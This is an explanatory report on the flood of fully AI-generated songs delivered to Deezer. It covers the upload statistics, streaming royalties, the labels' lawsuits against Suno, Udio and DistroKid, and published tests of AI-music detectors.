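# AI-generated songs on Deezer and the record labels' lawsuits over AI training

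## How songs reach Deezer, how they earn money, and who is suing

Deezer is a French music streaming service that launched in 2007 and competes with Spotify and Apple Music. Since the beginning of 2025, it has run detection software on the new tracks it receives to identify AI-generated songs, and it publishes the counts. News reports in October 2026 cited one of these counts, about 90,000 songs a day with both machine-generated vocals and instruments. At the time, Universal Music Group and Sony Music, the two largest record companies in the world, were suing Suno, the company behind a leading song generator. They accuse Suno of copying their recordings without permission to build the generator. Both stories raise the question of whether a mass of machine-made songs takes listeners and money away from the recordings used to train the generators.

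### The October 2026 reports

Deezer says people upload about 90,000 entirely AI-generated songs to the service every day, roughly half of all new uploads. The Economist reported the figure on 5 October in an article about the record companies and AI, and *Skivbranschen tvingas närma sig AI-musik* (Stenlund, 2026) repeated it a day later on the Swedish business site Realtid. Deezer gave the number again on 13 October in a press release about a switch that will let users hide such songs from their search results. The release, *AI music toggle lets users filter content* (Wendel, 2026), puts the number at "nearly 90,000" tracks a day and the share at more than 50% of daily deliveries "on peak days".

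The release is more cautious. If AI tracks pass the halfway mark on peak days, their share on an ordinary day is presumably somewhat lower. The figure of 90,000 songs a day was also a few months old by then, having appeared in the headline of RTL's *90.000 chansons générées par IA chaque jour* (2026), a 21 July interview with Deezer's chief executive, Alexis Lanternier.

All the news reports of this figure rest on one measurement, which Deezer made by running its own detector on the songs delivered to it. Deezer also licenses the detector to other companies, so it stands to gain from attention to the problem. The figure is still useful because Deezer sees everything distributors send it, but outsiders can't easily repeat the count.

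### From a prompt to the catalogue

Someone who wants a country ballad about a railway line closing can type that request into Suno or its smaller rival Udio and get back a finished recording, with lyrics, vocals and instruments. Both hobbyists and Grammy-winning producers use these services, according to NPR's *The grueling fight over who profits from AI music* (2026). Suno's chief executive, Mikey Shulman, said in February 2026 that the company had more than two million paying subscribers.

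Streaming services generally take music from record labels and from distributors, which deliver recordings on behalf of artists. So she opens an account with a distributor such as DistroKid, uploads the file and adds a title, an artist name and a cover picture. DistroKid sends these to Deezer, Spotify and other services, where the ballad appears in the same catalogue as other music. If Deezer's detector recognises the track, Deezer labels it and keeps it out of recommendations. As of October 2026, Deezer had not removed such tracks or cut them off from royalties in general, though Wendel mentioned both as possible later steps.

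Making and uploading a thousand songs costs little more than making and uploading one, because the generator charges a subscription and DistroKid charges a flat fee for unlimited uploads. *DistroKid moves to dismiss Universal Music's AI slop suit* (Boles, 2026) reports the company's argument that extra uploads bring it no extra income, so it has no reason to welcome bad actors. That may be right about DistroKid's incentives, but uploaders still have the same incentive to upload in bulk.

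DistroKid says it handles about 40% of the world's new releases and has more than four million artists as users, Boles reports. According to court filings described by Houghton (2026) in *UMG, Sony Sue DistroKid To Reveal Scale Of Suno, AI Music*, the company delivered nearly 12 million tracks to one major streaming service in six months, or around 65,000 a day. That was more than half of what the service received. The total includes human-made music, and nobody has published how many of the tracks were AI-generated.

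Boles cites a quarterly report on 1,551 AI-made tracks from early 2026, of which 90.4% came from Suno and 75.8% were distributed through DistroKid. Houghton cites a slightly larger sample, 1,743 tracks by 886 artists, with nearly the same shares. People had submitted the tracks in the quarterly report to a chart, so their makers wanted an audience and were open about using AI. Someone who uploads thousands of songs under invented names has little reason to enter a chart, so the shares are probably a decent guide to AI hobbyists and a weaker one to the 90,000 AI songs Deezer receives each day.

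### How a generator learns to make a recording

A digital recording is a long list of numbers, 44,100 per second for each channel at CD quality. That is too many for a model to handle directly, so a program first compresses the sound into a much shorter series of codes, which a decoder can turn back into sound. MusicGen, a research system that Meta released in 2023, represents each second of music as 50 steps of four codes each.

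During training, the model receives the codes for a stretch of an existing recording, along with a description of the music, and predicts the codes that come next. The training program compares the prediction with the actual codes and adjusts the model's parameters slightly to make the right ones more likely. Over many recordings, the parameters come to reflect regularities such as how a chorus follows a verse or what a steel guitar sounds like behind a voice. To make a new song, the model starts from the user's prompt and picks a likely code, then a likely next one, and so on to the end. The decoder then turns the codes into sound. Other generators use a method called diffusion. They learn to remove noise from recordings, then produce music by starting with pure noise and removing it step by step. Suno and Udio have not published their full designs, but both methods need a large stock of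 example recordings.

Two features of this process matter for the lawsuits. First, the finished model is a set of parameters and does not work by splicing together stored songs, although it can sometimes reproduce passages that appeared often in its training data. Second, the company must have copies of the recordings on its computers before training can start. Suno has acknowledged in court that its training data included essentially every music file of reasonable quality on the open internet, NPR reported.

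### Fully AI-generated and AI-assisted music

Deezer's count covers only fully AI-generated tracks, meaning those whose vocals and instruments all come from a generator. Many musicians use AI for only part of their work. *Deezer-Ipsos Survey* (Wendel, 2026) also distinguishes artists who use AI to create a full track with little human involvement from those who use it to produce, mix or master a recording.

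Whether a recording counts as fully AI-generated depends on how its sound was made, not on how much work went into it. A recording counts if a songwriter spends a week on the lyrics and then has Suno sing and play them, but not if a band plays its own parts and leaves the mixing to software. Because the figure of 90,000 a day counts finished recordings in which nobody sang or played, it is a poor measure of how widely musicians use AI.

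### The royalty pool

Streaming services do not pay a fixed price per play. As NPR explains it, a service adds up what all its subscribers pay, sets aside a portion for music, and divides that portion by all the plays of all the music on the platform. Roughly, then, a track earns

pool × (plays of the track ÷ plays of all tracks).

Real services adjust this rule, but an example with invented round numbers shows the principle. If a pool of €1,000,000 is divided among 100 million plays in a month, each play earns one cent, and a song with 50,000 plays earns €500. If AI songs then replace two million plays of human-made songs, human-made music keeps 98 million of the 100 million plays and receives €980,000. If people play the AI songs on top of what they played before, human-made music has 100 million of 102 million plays and receives about €980,400. The loss is close to 2% either way, because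 subscribers pay the same monthly price however much they listen. AI songs would enlarge the pool only if they brought in new subscribers.

The number of uploads doesn't affect this calculation, so even 90,000 songs take no money from anyone if nobody plays them. Krystle Delgado, an entertainment lawyer whom NPR interviewed, argues that by "simple math" AI music will at some point drown out human-made music, since both draw on one pool. She is right about the pool, but her conclusion follows only if people, or machines posing as people, play AI songs in proportion to their number, and we can't tell that from upload counts.

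Some plays come from bots posing as listeners, which is streaming fraud. Because uploads are so cheap, someone can spread bot plays over many songs so that no single track stands out. Under the simple rule, a thousand tracks with 100 plays each earn as much as one track with 100,000. Every fake play that a service fails to catch reduces the value of the genuine ones. Deezer says it excludes manipulated plays from royalty payments when it detects them.

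### Two copyrights in every song

A recorded song has two copyrights. One covers the composition (the melody and words) and usually belongs to the songwriters or their publisher. The other covers the sound recording, the particular performance that a label releases. June Carter and Merle Kilgore wrote "Ring of Fire", and Johnny Cash recorded it in 1963 for Columbia, now a Sony label. A singer who performs the song today uses the composition but not Cash's recording.

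The labels' suits against the generators mainly concern recordings, while publishers are suing separately over compositions. The music company Reservoir, for instance, sued Suno on 21 October 2026 over 1,050 compositions, including "Ring of Fire", according to Music Business Worldwide's *Suno and Anthropic sued by Reservoir over songs by Joni Mitchell* (2026).

In US law, the copyright in a recording protects against copying the recorded sounds, but not against independently made imitations of them. An AI song that merely resembles a label's artist would therefore be hard to challenge under that copyright. The label has a much stronger claim over the copies a company made to train its model.

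### Who is suing whom

The three major record companies, Universal, Sony and Warner Music Group, sued Suno and Udio in June 2024. Warner has since settled with both, and Universal has settled with Udio. As of the first week of December 2026, Universal and Sony were still suing Suno, and Sony was still suing Udio. Boles wrote on 5 December about continuing fights over evidence in the Suno litigation, and Bot Mutiny's *Udio Must Give Sony a Sample of Its Prompt Logs* (2026) covers a court order of 1 December with a deadline later that month.

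The remaining plaintiffs have also widened their claims. Sony filed a second suit against Udio in July 2026, over thousands of recordings, after the court refused to let it expand the first, according to Law360's *Sony Lobs Another Copyright Suit Against AI Music Generator*. Universal and Sony labels filed a second suit against Suno on 18 September, which lists 60,202 recordings, according to PayAuthors' *Universal and Sony labels file a second suit against Suno* (2026). That suit concerns Suno's newest models, v6, which Suno says it trained on licensed music, its users' creations and its own work. The labels call this a roundabout way of training on unlicensed music, according to Campbell's *Sony Music and UMG say Suno's new models still violates their copyright* (2026).

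Universal also sued the distributor DistroKid in Delaware on 15 September. It accuses DistroKid of continuing to distribute sped-up and slowed-down copies of Universal's recordings, an ordinary infringement claim that doesn't depend on AI. It also accuses DistroKid of presenting itself as an ally against AI "slop" while flooding streaming services with it and so diverting royalties. Universal says it does not object in this case to clearly labelled AI music. On 4 December DistroKid asked the court to dismiss the case, arguing among other things that Universal, with about 35% of the recorded-music market, would gain more from inflated plays than a distributor would. In a shared pool of fixed size, this is true only for inflated plays of Universal's own tracks, because fake plays of other tracks reduce Universal's share.

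DistroKid's records matter to the Suno case as well. In October, Universal and Sony asked a federal court in Manhattan to make DistroKid disclose, month by month, how many tracks its AI detector had analysed, how many it had flagged and what royalties those songs had earned. Houghton notes that Suno does not follow songs once users have exported them, so the labels need someone else's data to show where the songs went. Suno's defence is fair use, the US rule that permits some copying without permission. Suno has to establish that defence, and market harm is one of four factors a court weighs, so Houghton slightly overstates the point in writing that the labels must prove market harm to defeat it. Still, the labels' argument on market harm would be much stronger with DistroKid's royalty figures than with upload counts alone.

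## What Deezer's upload counts show

Deezer has published a new count of fully AI-generated tracks every few months since it began using its detector. In about seventeen months, the number rose from roughly 10,000 a day to roughly 90,000. Deezer also publishes these tracks' share of all deliveries, and the two figures together show that the amount of other music delivered has hardly changed.

### The series since January 2025

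Deezer (2025) gave the first figure, 10,000 AI-generated tracks uploaded a day, when it announced its detector on 24 January 2025. The company has since rewritten that page and added newer data, but the original numbers match those in *10,000 AI tracks uploaded daily to Deezer, platform reveals*, which Music Business Worldwide published at the time. In its later releases, Deezer reported over 20,000 tracks a day in April 2025 and over 30,000 in September 2025. Wendel, Deezer's press contact, gave a figure of about 50,000 that November. Deezer then reported about 60,000 in January 2026, almost 75,000 in April 2026 and, in a July 2026 release covering June, 90,000.

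Two columns in the table are calculated. The total number of deliveries is the number of AI tracks divided by their share of deliveries. The number of tracks that Deezer did not flag is that total minus the AI tracks.

| Period | AI tracks a day | Share of deliveries | All deliveries a day (calculated) | Not flagged as AI (calculated) | Published |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| January 2025 | about 10,000 | about 10% | 100,000 | 90,000 | Deezer, 24 January 2025 |
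| April 2025 | over 20,000 | over 18% | 111,000 | 91,000 | Deezer, 16 April 2025 |
| September 2025 | over 30,000 | over 28% | 107,000 | 77,000 | Deezer, 11 September 2025 |
| November 2025 | about 50,000 | 34% | 147,000 | 97,000 | Wendel, 12 November 2025 |
| January 2026 | about 60,000 | 39% | 154,000 | 94,000 | Deezer, 29 January 2026 |
| April 2026 | almost 75,000 | 44% | 170,000 | 95,000 | Deezer, 20 April 2026 |
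| June 2026 | about 90,000 | over 50% on peak days | 180,000 or more | 90,000 or more | Deezer, 21 July 2026 |

Only the figures for January and June 2026 are averages over a stated month. For the other rows, Deezer says how many tracks it "is receiving" each day without naming the period it measured.

### What "90,000 a day" refers to

Deezer received an average of 90,000 fully AI-generated tracks per day in June 2026. It published the figure on 21 July, and Wendel repeated it on 13 October in the release about the search filter.

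Deezer tends to reuse its latest number until it has a new one. When it launched a free tool for checking playlists on 11 June 2026, its release still gave the April figures of nearly 75,000 a day and 44%. The average for June turned out to be 90,000. The repetition in October is therefore poor evidence that growth had stopped over the summer, though it doesn't show that growth continued either.

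Deezer reported in July that AI music had passed 50% of new uploads for the first time on "peak days" in June. Its headline left out the limit to peak days, and Lanternier spoke of half of all daily uploads. Some of the coverage also left it out. Paste's *Over half of new Deezer uploads are AI-generated* makes the broader claim in its title, as does Belfiore's (2026) French report, *Deezer : plus de la moitié des titres soumis chaque jour sont générés* ("Deezer: more than half of the tracks submitted each day are generated").

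Deezer did not say in July how many peak days there were or what the average share for the month was. If about 95,000 other tracks arrived per day in June, as in April, then AI tracks made up about 49% of the daily total (90,000 of 185,000). On that estimate, the headlines were only slightly wrong. Passing 50% is less significant than it sounds, because the share can also rise above that level on a day when unusually few human-made tracks arrive.

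### Nearly all the growth comes from AI tracks

Between January 2025 and April 2026, total deliveries rose by about 70,000 tracks a day, of which AI tracks account for 65,000. The remaining 5,000 or so is smaller than the uncertainty created by Deezer's rounding. The published figures for January 2025 would fit any count of AI tracks between 9,500 and 10,500 a day and any share between 9.5% and 10.5%, so the number of unflagged tracks could be anywhere from 81,000 to 100,000 a day.

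Rounding may also explain why the September 2025 figures leave only 77,000 unflagged tracks, well below the other rows. Deezer said "over 30,000" tracks were flagged. If the real number was 35,000, the same 28% share would leave 90,000 unflagged. Uploads of other music may have dropped temporarily, but loose rounding seems more likely.

Most of the additional AI tracks must be new arrivals, because total deliveries rose by more than two thirds while unflagged deliveries stayed roughly level. Some of the rise could in principle come from a better detector, since Deezer can add new generators to the list it recognises. But if that were the main cause, tracks would have moved from the unflagged group to the flagged one, so unflagged deliveries would have fallen and the total would have stayed the same.

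Growth in daily deliveries of AI-generated songs has slowed in percentage terms but sped up in absolute terms. Deliveries doubled from 10,000 to 20,000 a day in the first three months of the series, whereas the most recent doubling, to 90,000, took about eight months. The daily count grew by about 4,000 per month in the year to January 2026 and by about 6,000 per month from then until June.

AI's share of deliveries will increasingly understate that growth. If AI deliveries doubled again to 180,000 a day while other music stayed at 95,000, the share would rise only from 49% to about 65%.

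If AI songs were already driving musicians out of business, one might expect Deezer to receive fewer human-made tracks, but deliveries of those tracks held steady up to June 2026. This is only weak evidence that AI songs aren't harming the market for human recordings. Uploading is so cheap that musicians may keep releasing songs even as their income falls. The series also starts in January 2025, when AI tracks were already a tenth of deliveries, so there is no earlier trend to compare with. If human-made deliveries had been growing quickly before then, the steady level since would be a slowdown.

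### The running totals don't match the daily counts

In January 2026, Deezer reported that it had detected and tagged over 13.4 million AI tracks in 2025. Wendel later gave a total of over 42 million for January 2025 to August 2026. Deezer removed these tracks from its recommendations but not from the service.

The difference between the two totals is 28.6 million tracks for the first eight months of 2026, or about 118,000 a day over 243 days. That is far above even the June average of 90,000.

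The subtraction may not be valid, because Deezer describes the two totals differently. It started putting visible tags on AI music only in June 2025, so "detected and tagged" may cover a different set of tracks from those it kept out of recommendations. But there is a mismatch even with the larger total alone. A generous estimate assumes that daily uploads of AI tracks reached each new level as soon as Deezer announced the previous one: 20,000 a day from the start of 2025, 30,000 from mid-April, 50,000 from mid-September and so on, up to 90,000 from late April 2026 to the end of August. Over all 608 days, this gives about 32 million tracks, 10 million short of the larger total.

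The same generous method gives 12.6 million tracks for 2025, fairly close to Deezer's 13.4 million. Most of the unexplained tracks therefore either date from the period since January 2026 or come from something Deezer began counting after that.

Wendel gives the 42 million without explaining how it relates to the daily counts. There are at least three possible explanations:

- **Older tracks.** Deezer may have run its detector over music that was already in its catalogue. The total would then include songs delivered before 2025, while the daily counts cover only new deliveries. This probably accounts for some of the gap but not all of it. At the rate of January 2025, it would have taken almost three years to accumulate 10 million AI tracks, and the rate was presumably lower before that.

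- **Repeated scans.** A newer version of the detector may have caught tracks that an older version missed on delivery. In that case the published daily counts are too low. That would be hard to reconcile with Deezer's statement that it misses only about two AI tracks in a thousand.

- **Counting by album.** Deezer tags a whole album if it detects at least one AI track on it, and Wendel reports more than 14 million tagged albums since June 2025. If the total includes every track on those albums, it is higher than the number of tracks that the detector actually flagged. Wendel does call all 42 million AI-generated, which counts against this explanation.

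A combination of older tracks and repeated scans seems most likely, but only Deezer could confirm it, for instance by publishing how many of the 42 million arrived each month. Until then, the daily counts are the better measure of uploads because they come with a share of deliveries, which lets outsiders check them for consistency, as in the table. The figure of 118,000 a day can't be checked this way, so it isn't reliable as an upload rate.

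### Uploads are not uploaders or listeners

The daily count measures supply. Deezer says that most of the AI tracks it receives get no plays and that AI music makes up only 1% to 3% of streams on the service.

It is also unclear how many people are behind the uploads. A daily count of 90,000 tracks could come from 90,000 hobbyists uploading one song each or from 90 accounts uploading a thousand each. If it came from the 90 accounts, a distributor could stop most of the uploads by closing a small number of accounts. Deezer says that people upload these tracks mainly to commit fraud, which suggests that bulk uploaders play a large part, but it bases that claim on streaming patterns and has not published a count of uploaders with the daily figures.

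Deezer does not say in its releases whether it counts a recording once or twice when an uploader sends it through two distributors or under two titles. If it counts every delivery, the number of distinct AI songs is lower than 90,000 a day. Human-made music has duplicates too, so counting them could raise or lower the AI percentage.

The upload counts also don't measure how many AI songs are currently available on Deezer. At the April 2026 rate, more than two million AI tracks arrived per month. But in July Deezer announced that it would remove AI tracks used for fraud and those that nobody had streamed for at least six months. Most AI tracks are never played, so the second rule could apply to a very large number of them. If Deezer enforces it, the number of AI songs in the catalogue could level off or fall even as uploads keep rising.

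The 95,000 or so tracks that Deezer doesn't flag each day include AI-assisted songs. Lanternier told Reuters that these remain harder to detect, according to Asharq Al-Awsat's *Deezer to Launch AI Music Filter as Survey Finds User Demand* (2026). The amount of music made entirely by people could therefore be shrinking even if the number of unflagged tracks stays the same.

### How far the counts apply to other services

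Deezer has sometimes presented its figures as if they described the whole industry. In the headline of its September 2025 release, it claimed that AI accounted for 28% of all music delivered "to streaming", and it used similar wording in its April headline. Both percentages were based only on deliveries to Deezer.

Other streaming services probably receive similar numbers of AI-generated songs, since distributors send the same songs to many services. An uploader who hopes for royalties has little reason to leave out Spotify, which is much larger than Deezer. The numbers won't match exactly, because services can reject different tracks and uploaders can choose where to send their music.

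The court filings about DistroKid allow a rough comparison with Deezer. If DistroKid's about 65,000 tracks a day were more than half of what one major service received, that service received fewer than 130,000 a day from all sources. The table gives Deezer between 100,000 and 147,000 a day in 2025 and more in 2026. The two services thus seem to receive new music on a similar scale, which gives some support to the calculated totals but can't confirm the AI share.

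People also save AI songs on other streaming services. Deezer can see this because new users often bring their playlists with them, and it can run its detector on those. In June 2026 Deezer reported that 43% of people switching from other services had AI tracks in their playlists. Wendel put the figure at nearly 57% for more than 53,000 people who joined in October.

These percentages are a poor guide to the amount of AI music, though, because a person with one AI song among thousands counts as much as a person who listens to nothing else. Counting everyone with at least one AI track also magnifies the effect of the detector's mistakes. Deezer says the detector wrongly flags fewer than one human-made track in 10,000. If the rate were one in 10,000 and the errors were independent, about 10% of people with 1,000 human-made songs in their playlists would appear to have an AI track, as would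 about 39% of people with 5,000. The real error rate may be much lower, but it is hard to tell how much of the 57% is genuine without knowing that rate and the size of the playlists. The rise since June is a little more informative if the detector and the kind of people who switch stayed much the same.

A proper check on Deezer's series would need another company to use a different detector on the songs it receives. A company that licenses Deezer's detector would count different deliveries but repeat any systematic mistakes in the software. The monthly detector figures that Universal and Sony are seeking from DistroKid would be more useful, because they could show whether the rise on Deezer also appears where many of the songs enter the system.

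## How AI-music detectors work and how they do in tests

Deezer's upload counts depend on the accuracy of its detector. Deezer says in a July press release, *AI music has surpassed 50% of new music uploads* (2026), that the tool misses about 2 in 1,000 AI-generated tracks and wrongly flags fewer than 1 in 10,000 human-made ones. Published tests of similar methods make those rates believable for complete, unaltered songs from generators the detector has trained on. Detectors do much worse on edited audio and songs from unfamiliar generators, and their errors there are mostly AI music mistaken for human music. Deezer's figure of 90,000 AI tracks a day is therefore more likely too low than too high, although it may include some songs with human singing.

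### The traces a decoder leaves

*A Fourier Explanation of AI-music Artifacts* (2025), by Deezer's research team, explains why detection works. The decoder that turns a song generator's compressed codes back into sound leaves traces in the audio. In the 48 kHz version of Encodec, a widely used audio compression program, the decoder turns 150 steps for each second of music into 48,000 numbers. It does this in four stages, which multiply the number of steps by 8, 5, 4 and 2.

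Each stage is a transposed convolution, also called a deconvolution. It multiplies the number of steps by its stride, k. To do this, it first inserts k − 1 zeros between neighbouring values, then runs a kernel, a short list of learned weights, over the result to fill the gaps.

The inserted zeros leave a trace. Suppose a layer with a stride of 8 receives 6,000 values per second and puts out 48,000. If its input is constant, say 3, 3, 3 and so on, inserting the zeros gives 3, 0, 0, 0, 0, 0, 0, 0, 3, 0 and so on. This pulse repeats 6,000 times a second, so it contains tones at 6,000 hertz (cycles per second) and at multiples of that frequency. The signals inside a real network aren't constant, but their average is usually some way from zero, and it has the same effect as the constant input.

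In general, let f_s be the hidden sampling frequency, meaning the number of values per second that the layer receives. The layer then creates peaks of energy at the frequencies

n × f_s, for n = 0, 1, …, ⌊k/2⌋,

where ⌊k/2⌋ is k/2 rounded down. The series stops there because a signal with k × f_s values per second can only represent frequencies up to half that number. With f_s = 6,000 and k = 8, there are five peaks, at 0, 6,000, 12,000, 18,000 and 24,000 hertz.

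In practice, the kernel makes some peaks taller and others shorter. It could in principle remove them all. Eight equal weights, for instance, would turn the pulse in the example back into a constant. But a kernel often has only three, five or seven weights, and training is unlikely to arrive at values that cancel every peak. Inserting zeros provably creates the peaks, but the evidence that they survive the rest of the network is experimental.

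Later stages copy the peaks that earlier stages made. If P is the product of all the strides, the finished audio can have ⌊P/2⌋ + 1 peaks. For Encodec, P is 8 × 5 × 4 × 2 = 320, which gives 161 peaks, one every 150 hertz from 0 to 24,000. Deezer says such traces are usually inaudible.

The formula contains only strides and sampling frequencies, so the positions of the peaks should depend on the network's architecture and not on the music it was trained on. Deezer's team checked this by training another audio compressor, DAC, four times. They trained it twice on the Free Music Archive, an open collection of recordings, with different random starting weights, and once on each of two other collections. The peaks appeared at the same frequencies all four times, with slightly different heights.

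This limits how useful detectors are in the record labels' lawsuits. The peaks can help show that a track came from Suno, but not whose recordings Suno trained on.

The team also found peaks in songs from Suno and Udio but couldn't compare them with the actual strides because it didn't have the companies' designs. *Tracing Decoder Artifacts for Compact Synthetic Speech Screening* (2026) reports similar narrow peaks in synthetic speech, near 6,000 and 10,000 hertz in 200 recordings from the speech generator CosyVoice2. Some speech decoders predict the frequency content of the sound and rebuild the audio from that, so the position of the peaks also depends on the rebuilding step. A song generator with an unusual decoder might likewise leave traces that existing detectors haven't been trained to recognize.

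### From peaks to a verdict

Deezer's team built a simple detector on this finding. It works in four steps:

1. It measures how much energy the track has at each frequency in many short stretches, then averages these measurements over time. Notes come and go, so the average blurs them, while the decoder's peaks stay at the same frequencies.

2. It subtracts a smooth baseline drawn through the low points of the averaged spectrum. What remains is a set of narrow peaks, which the team calls an artifact fingerprint.

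3. It keeps only a band of frequencies, typically 5,000 to 16,000 hertz. Melody dominates below that band, and MP3 compression discards much of what lies above it.

4. It applies logistic regression, a standard statistical method for yes-or-no questions. The detector multiplies the height x of the fingerprint at each frequency by a learned weight w, adds up the results with a constant b, and converts the sum into a probability p:

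p = 1 / (1 + e^−(b + w₁x₁ + w₂x₂ + …))

Frequencies where AI tracks have peaks tend to get positive weights. The detector flags a track if p is above a chosen threshold. Raising the threshold reduces false positives but lets more AI tracks through.

This detector has about 10,000 parameters. SpecTTTra, a neural network that other researchers built for the same task, has about 20 million, but the two perform similarly on songs from generators they were trained on. After training on songs from Suno v3.5 and Udio 130, Deezer's simple detector caught every test song from both and classified 99.97% of human-made tracks as human-made.

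The simple detector did almost as well on songs from two older versions of Suno that weren't in its training data. But it caught only 39.83% of songs from Udio 32, which wasn't in its training data either. The team suspects that Udio changed its architecture between versions, which would have moved the peaks. SpecTTTra caught 96% of the Udio 32 songs, so they probably contain other traces that the simple detector doesn't use.

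### Deezer's own tool

Deezer runs a proprietary detector on its uploads. The method above is one component of it, according to *AI-Music Detection*, the notes Afchar, Meseguer-Brocal and colleagues wrote for their published code. They say the detector has several further layers and that its results can differ significantly from those of the published code.

In December 2024, Deezer applied for two patents on different ways to detect the signatures of synthetic audio. The European and US patent offices published the applications in June 2026. Deezer also says it has made significant progress in detecting music from generators its detector wasn't trained on, but it gives no error rate for such music.

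Tests of the published method are therefore only indirect evidence about Deezer's tool. But the company says its tool also relies on artifacts unique to each generator, so the tool probably shares the method's weaknesses unless Deezer has fixed them.

### Two different figures of 99.8%

Deezer advertises that its tool detects fully AI-generated music with 99.8% accuracy. *AI-Generated Music Detection and its Challenges*, an earlier paper by Deezer researchers (Afchar, Meseguer-Brocal and Hennequin, 2025), reports the same number, but for a laboratory test of a different detector.

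For that test, the researchers ran each of 25,000 tracks from the Free Music Archive through nine audio compressors and decoders. This gave them 250,000 recordings, consisting of the originals and nine reconstructions of each with the same musical content. They trained a small neural network to tell originals from reconstructions using 0.8-second snippets.

Because the human-made and AI sets contain the same songs, the network has to learn the decoder's traces. If the human-made tracks were mostly classical and the AI tracks mostly pop, it could score well by recognising classical music. The drawback is that the "AI" tracks were human performances passed through a decoder, not songs made from a prompt. As a check, the researchers also tested the network on 2,500 snippets from 50 tracks by the generator MusicGen, and it got 99.9% of them right.

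Afchar and colleagues spent much of the paper warning against relying on such scores. When they applied common audio edits that the network hadn't trained on, its detection rate for many reconstructions fell from nearly 100% to a few percent, though it still classified at least 99% of human-made tracks correctly. A network trained on one family of decoders also missed nearly all audio from other families.

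The researchers give the same explanation for both failures. The network learns to recognise particular traces and classifies a recording as human-made if it finds none of them. Such a detector can have very few false positives and still miss most of a new generator's output.

Further training on the edited audio or the new decoder brought accuracy back up. The researchers compare detectors to antivirus software, which needs regular updates because new threats keep appearing. They also criticise commercial detectors whose makers publish neither code nor research, because outsiders can't examine these tools properly. Deezer has published more than those companies, but its current tool is also closed.

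### Sped-up and slowed-down songs

People often change the speed of a recording without meaning to fool a detector. Sped-up songs are popular on TikTok, and Universal is suing DistroKid over such altered copies. Changing the speed shifts every peak to a different frequency, so the peaks no longer line up with a detector's weights if those are fixed to particular frequencies.

In July 2026, researchers from the French engineering school École Centrale de Lyon and Deezer proposed a fix in *Improved Robustness in AI-Generated Music Detection* (Dugelay, Barand and colleagues, 2026). A speed change multiplies all frequencies by the same factor, so if a peak moves from 6,000 to 6,600 hertz, one at 12,000 moves to 13,200. On an ordinary scale the second peak has moved twice as far, but on a logarithmic scale both have moved the same distance. The new detector therefore slides a learned pattern of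 peaks along a logarithmic scale and uses the position where it fits best. That position also shows how much the speed changed.

The team tested the new detector on 10,000 tracks, a mix of Suno v5 songs and human-made music from the Free Music Archive. They report F1 scores, which combine the share of AI tracks a detector catches with the share of its flags that are correct, and a perfect score is 1. On unaltered music, the new detector and the team's version of the older Deezer method both scored 0.998. On tracks with altered speeds, the new detector scored 0.986 and the older one 0.675, even though both had trained on altered tracks. On altered songs from Udio, the new detector scored 0.855.

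The improvement is large, but the detector only partly handled a related kind of edit, and Dugelay and colleagues did not test several others. The detector also needs retraining for each new generator, although that takes less than five minutes on a consumer graphics card. It is unclear whether Deezer's own tool already includes the fix.

Detectors could also use a song's lyrics. *Double Entendre* (Frohmann, 2025) presents a detector that combines lyrics with audio and works better on altered sound than earlier lyrics-based detectors. Lyrics are less useful evidence when a person wrote them and AI generated the vocals.

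### Unfamiliar generators and unfamiliar human music

The broadest of these tests is *MUSEBENCH* (Liu, Meerza and colleagues, 2026), which compared eleven detectors on 361,166 tracks in October 2026. The collection covers ten generators, including Suno and Udio. The detector labelled "Deezer" is the published method, which the researchers retrained, not the tool that Deezer uses.

On 10-second clips, the retrained method missed 2.8% of AI tracks and wrongly flagged 2.0% of human-made ones. On 30-second clips, these rates fell to 1.2% and 0.7%. Liu and colleagues then left one generator at a time out of the training data and tested the detector on that generator's music. The table shows results for seven of the ten generators, again on 10-second clips.

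| Generator | Missed after training on it | Missed without training on it |
|---|---|---|
| Suno (v2 to v3.5) | 1.4% | 1.7% |
| MusicGen | 0.3% | 3.4% |
| AudioLDM2 | 0.3% | 15.9% |
| Udio | 3.6% | 61.3% |
| Stable Audio Open | 1.8% | 92.7% |
| Riffusion | 3.6% | 96.6% |
| Lyria RealTime | 15.6% | 97.3% |

When it had not been trained on the generator being tested, the method missed less than 16% of the music from six of the ten generators and more than 60% from the other four, so an average would be misleading. How well it detects music from a new generator seems to depend heavily on whether that generator's traces resemble those in its training data.

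Liu and colleagues suggest that some generators resemble each other because their makers trained them on the same music. For this detector, a shared decoder design is a more likely explanation, since Deezer's team found the same peaks whatever music they trained on. For example, MusicGen and MAGNeT, another generator in the test, use Encodec-style decoders, and the detector transferred well to both.

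Other detectors did much better with unfamiliar generators. A neural network called ResNet18+Spec missed less than 1% of the music from each generator left out of its training. But it did badly on unfamiliar human music. Liu and colleagues ran the detectors on 8,672 tracks uploaded to the Free Music Archive before 2010, when today's generators didn't exist. ResNet18+Spec classified only 28.4% of these tracks as human-made, though it had made almost no mistakes in the standard test. It had presumably learned some peculiarity of the human recordings in its training data, which came from other sources.

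The published Deezer method did best on the older tracks, with 94.4% correct. It wrongly flagged the other 5.6%, far above the rate Deezer claims for its own tool. Deezer's researchers got much better results with the same method on the Free Music Archive, but they had also trained it on tracks from that archive. A detector's false positive rate on music similar to its training data can be a poor guide to its rate on other music.

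Two commercial detectors did worse than the published Deezer method in the standard test. Ircam Amplify missed 28.9% of AI tracks and wrongly flagged 9.0% of human-made ones, while Resemble AI, primarily a detector of fake speech, wrongly flagged 70.8% of human-made tracks. The research detectors had an advantage because Liu and colleagues had trained them on this collection, while neither company had trained its product on it. However, testing a finished product on a collection it wasn't trained on is more realistic, and nobody has published a comparable test of Deezer's tool.

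All the Suno songs in the collection come from old versions. Dugelay and colleagues' results suggest that the method also works on Suno v5 when trained on songs from that version, but neither study included Suno's v6 models, which the labels are now suing over.

### Music on television

Detectors have a harder time with television, where music often plays for a few seconds under speech. *AI-Generated Music Detection in Broadcast Monitoring* (López-Ayala, Cabello and colleagues, 2026) simulated this with 54.9 hours of audio, mixing speech with human-made music and with Suno v3.5's continuations of the same music. A neural network that had scored 99.97% on clean music fell to an F1 score of 27.6%. The best detector tested reached 61.1%.

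Detectors did even worse on real broadcasts. López-Ayala, Garcia de la Cruz and colleagues (2026) collected 40 hours of television recordings, about half with AI music and half with human-made music, for *Assessing AI-generated music detection in real-world broadcast monitoring*. A network trained on clean music scored 0.992 on clean tracks and 0.186 on the broadcasts. Training on music mixed with speech raised the broadcast score to 0.472.

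The researchers chose the AI tracks in the television recordings because five detectors had all flagged the clean versions, so the broadcast conditions must account for most of the drop. The recordings had poor sound quality and no frequencies above 4,000 hertz, so they lacked the entire band that Deezer's published method normally uses.

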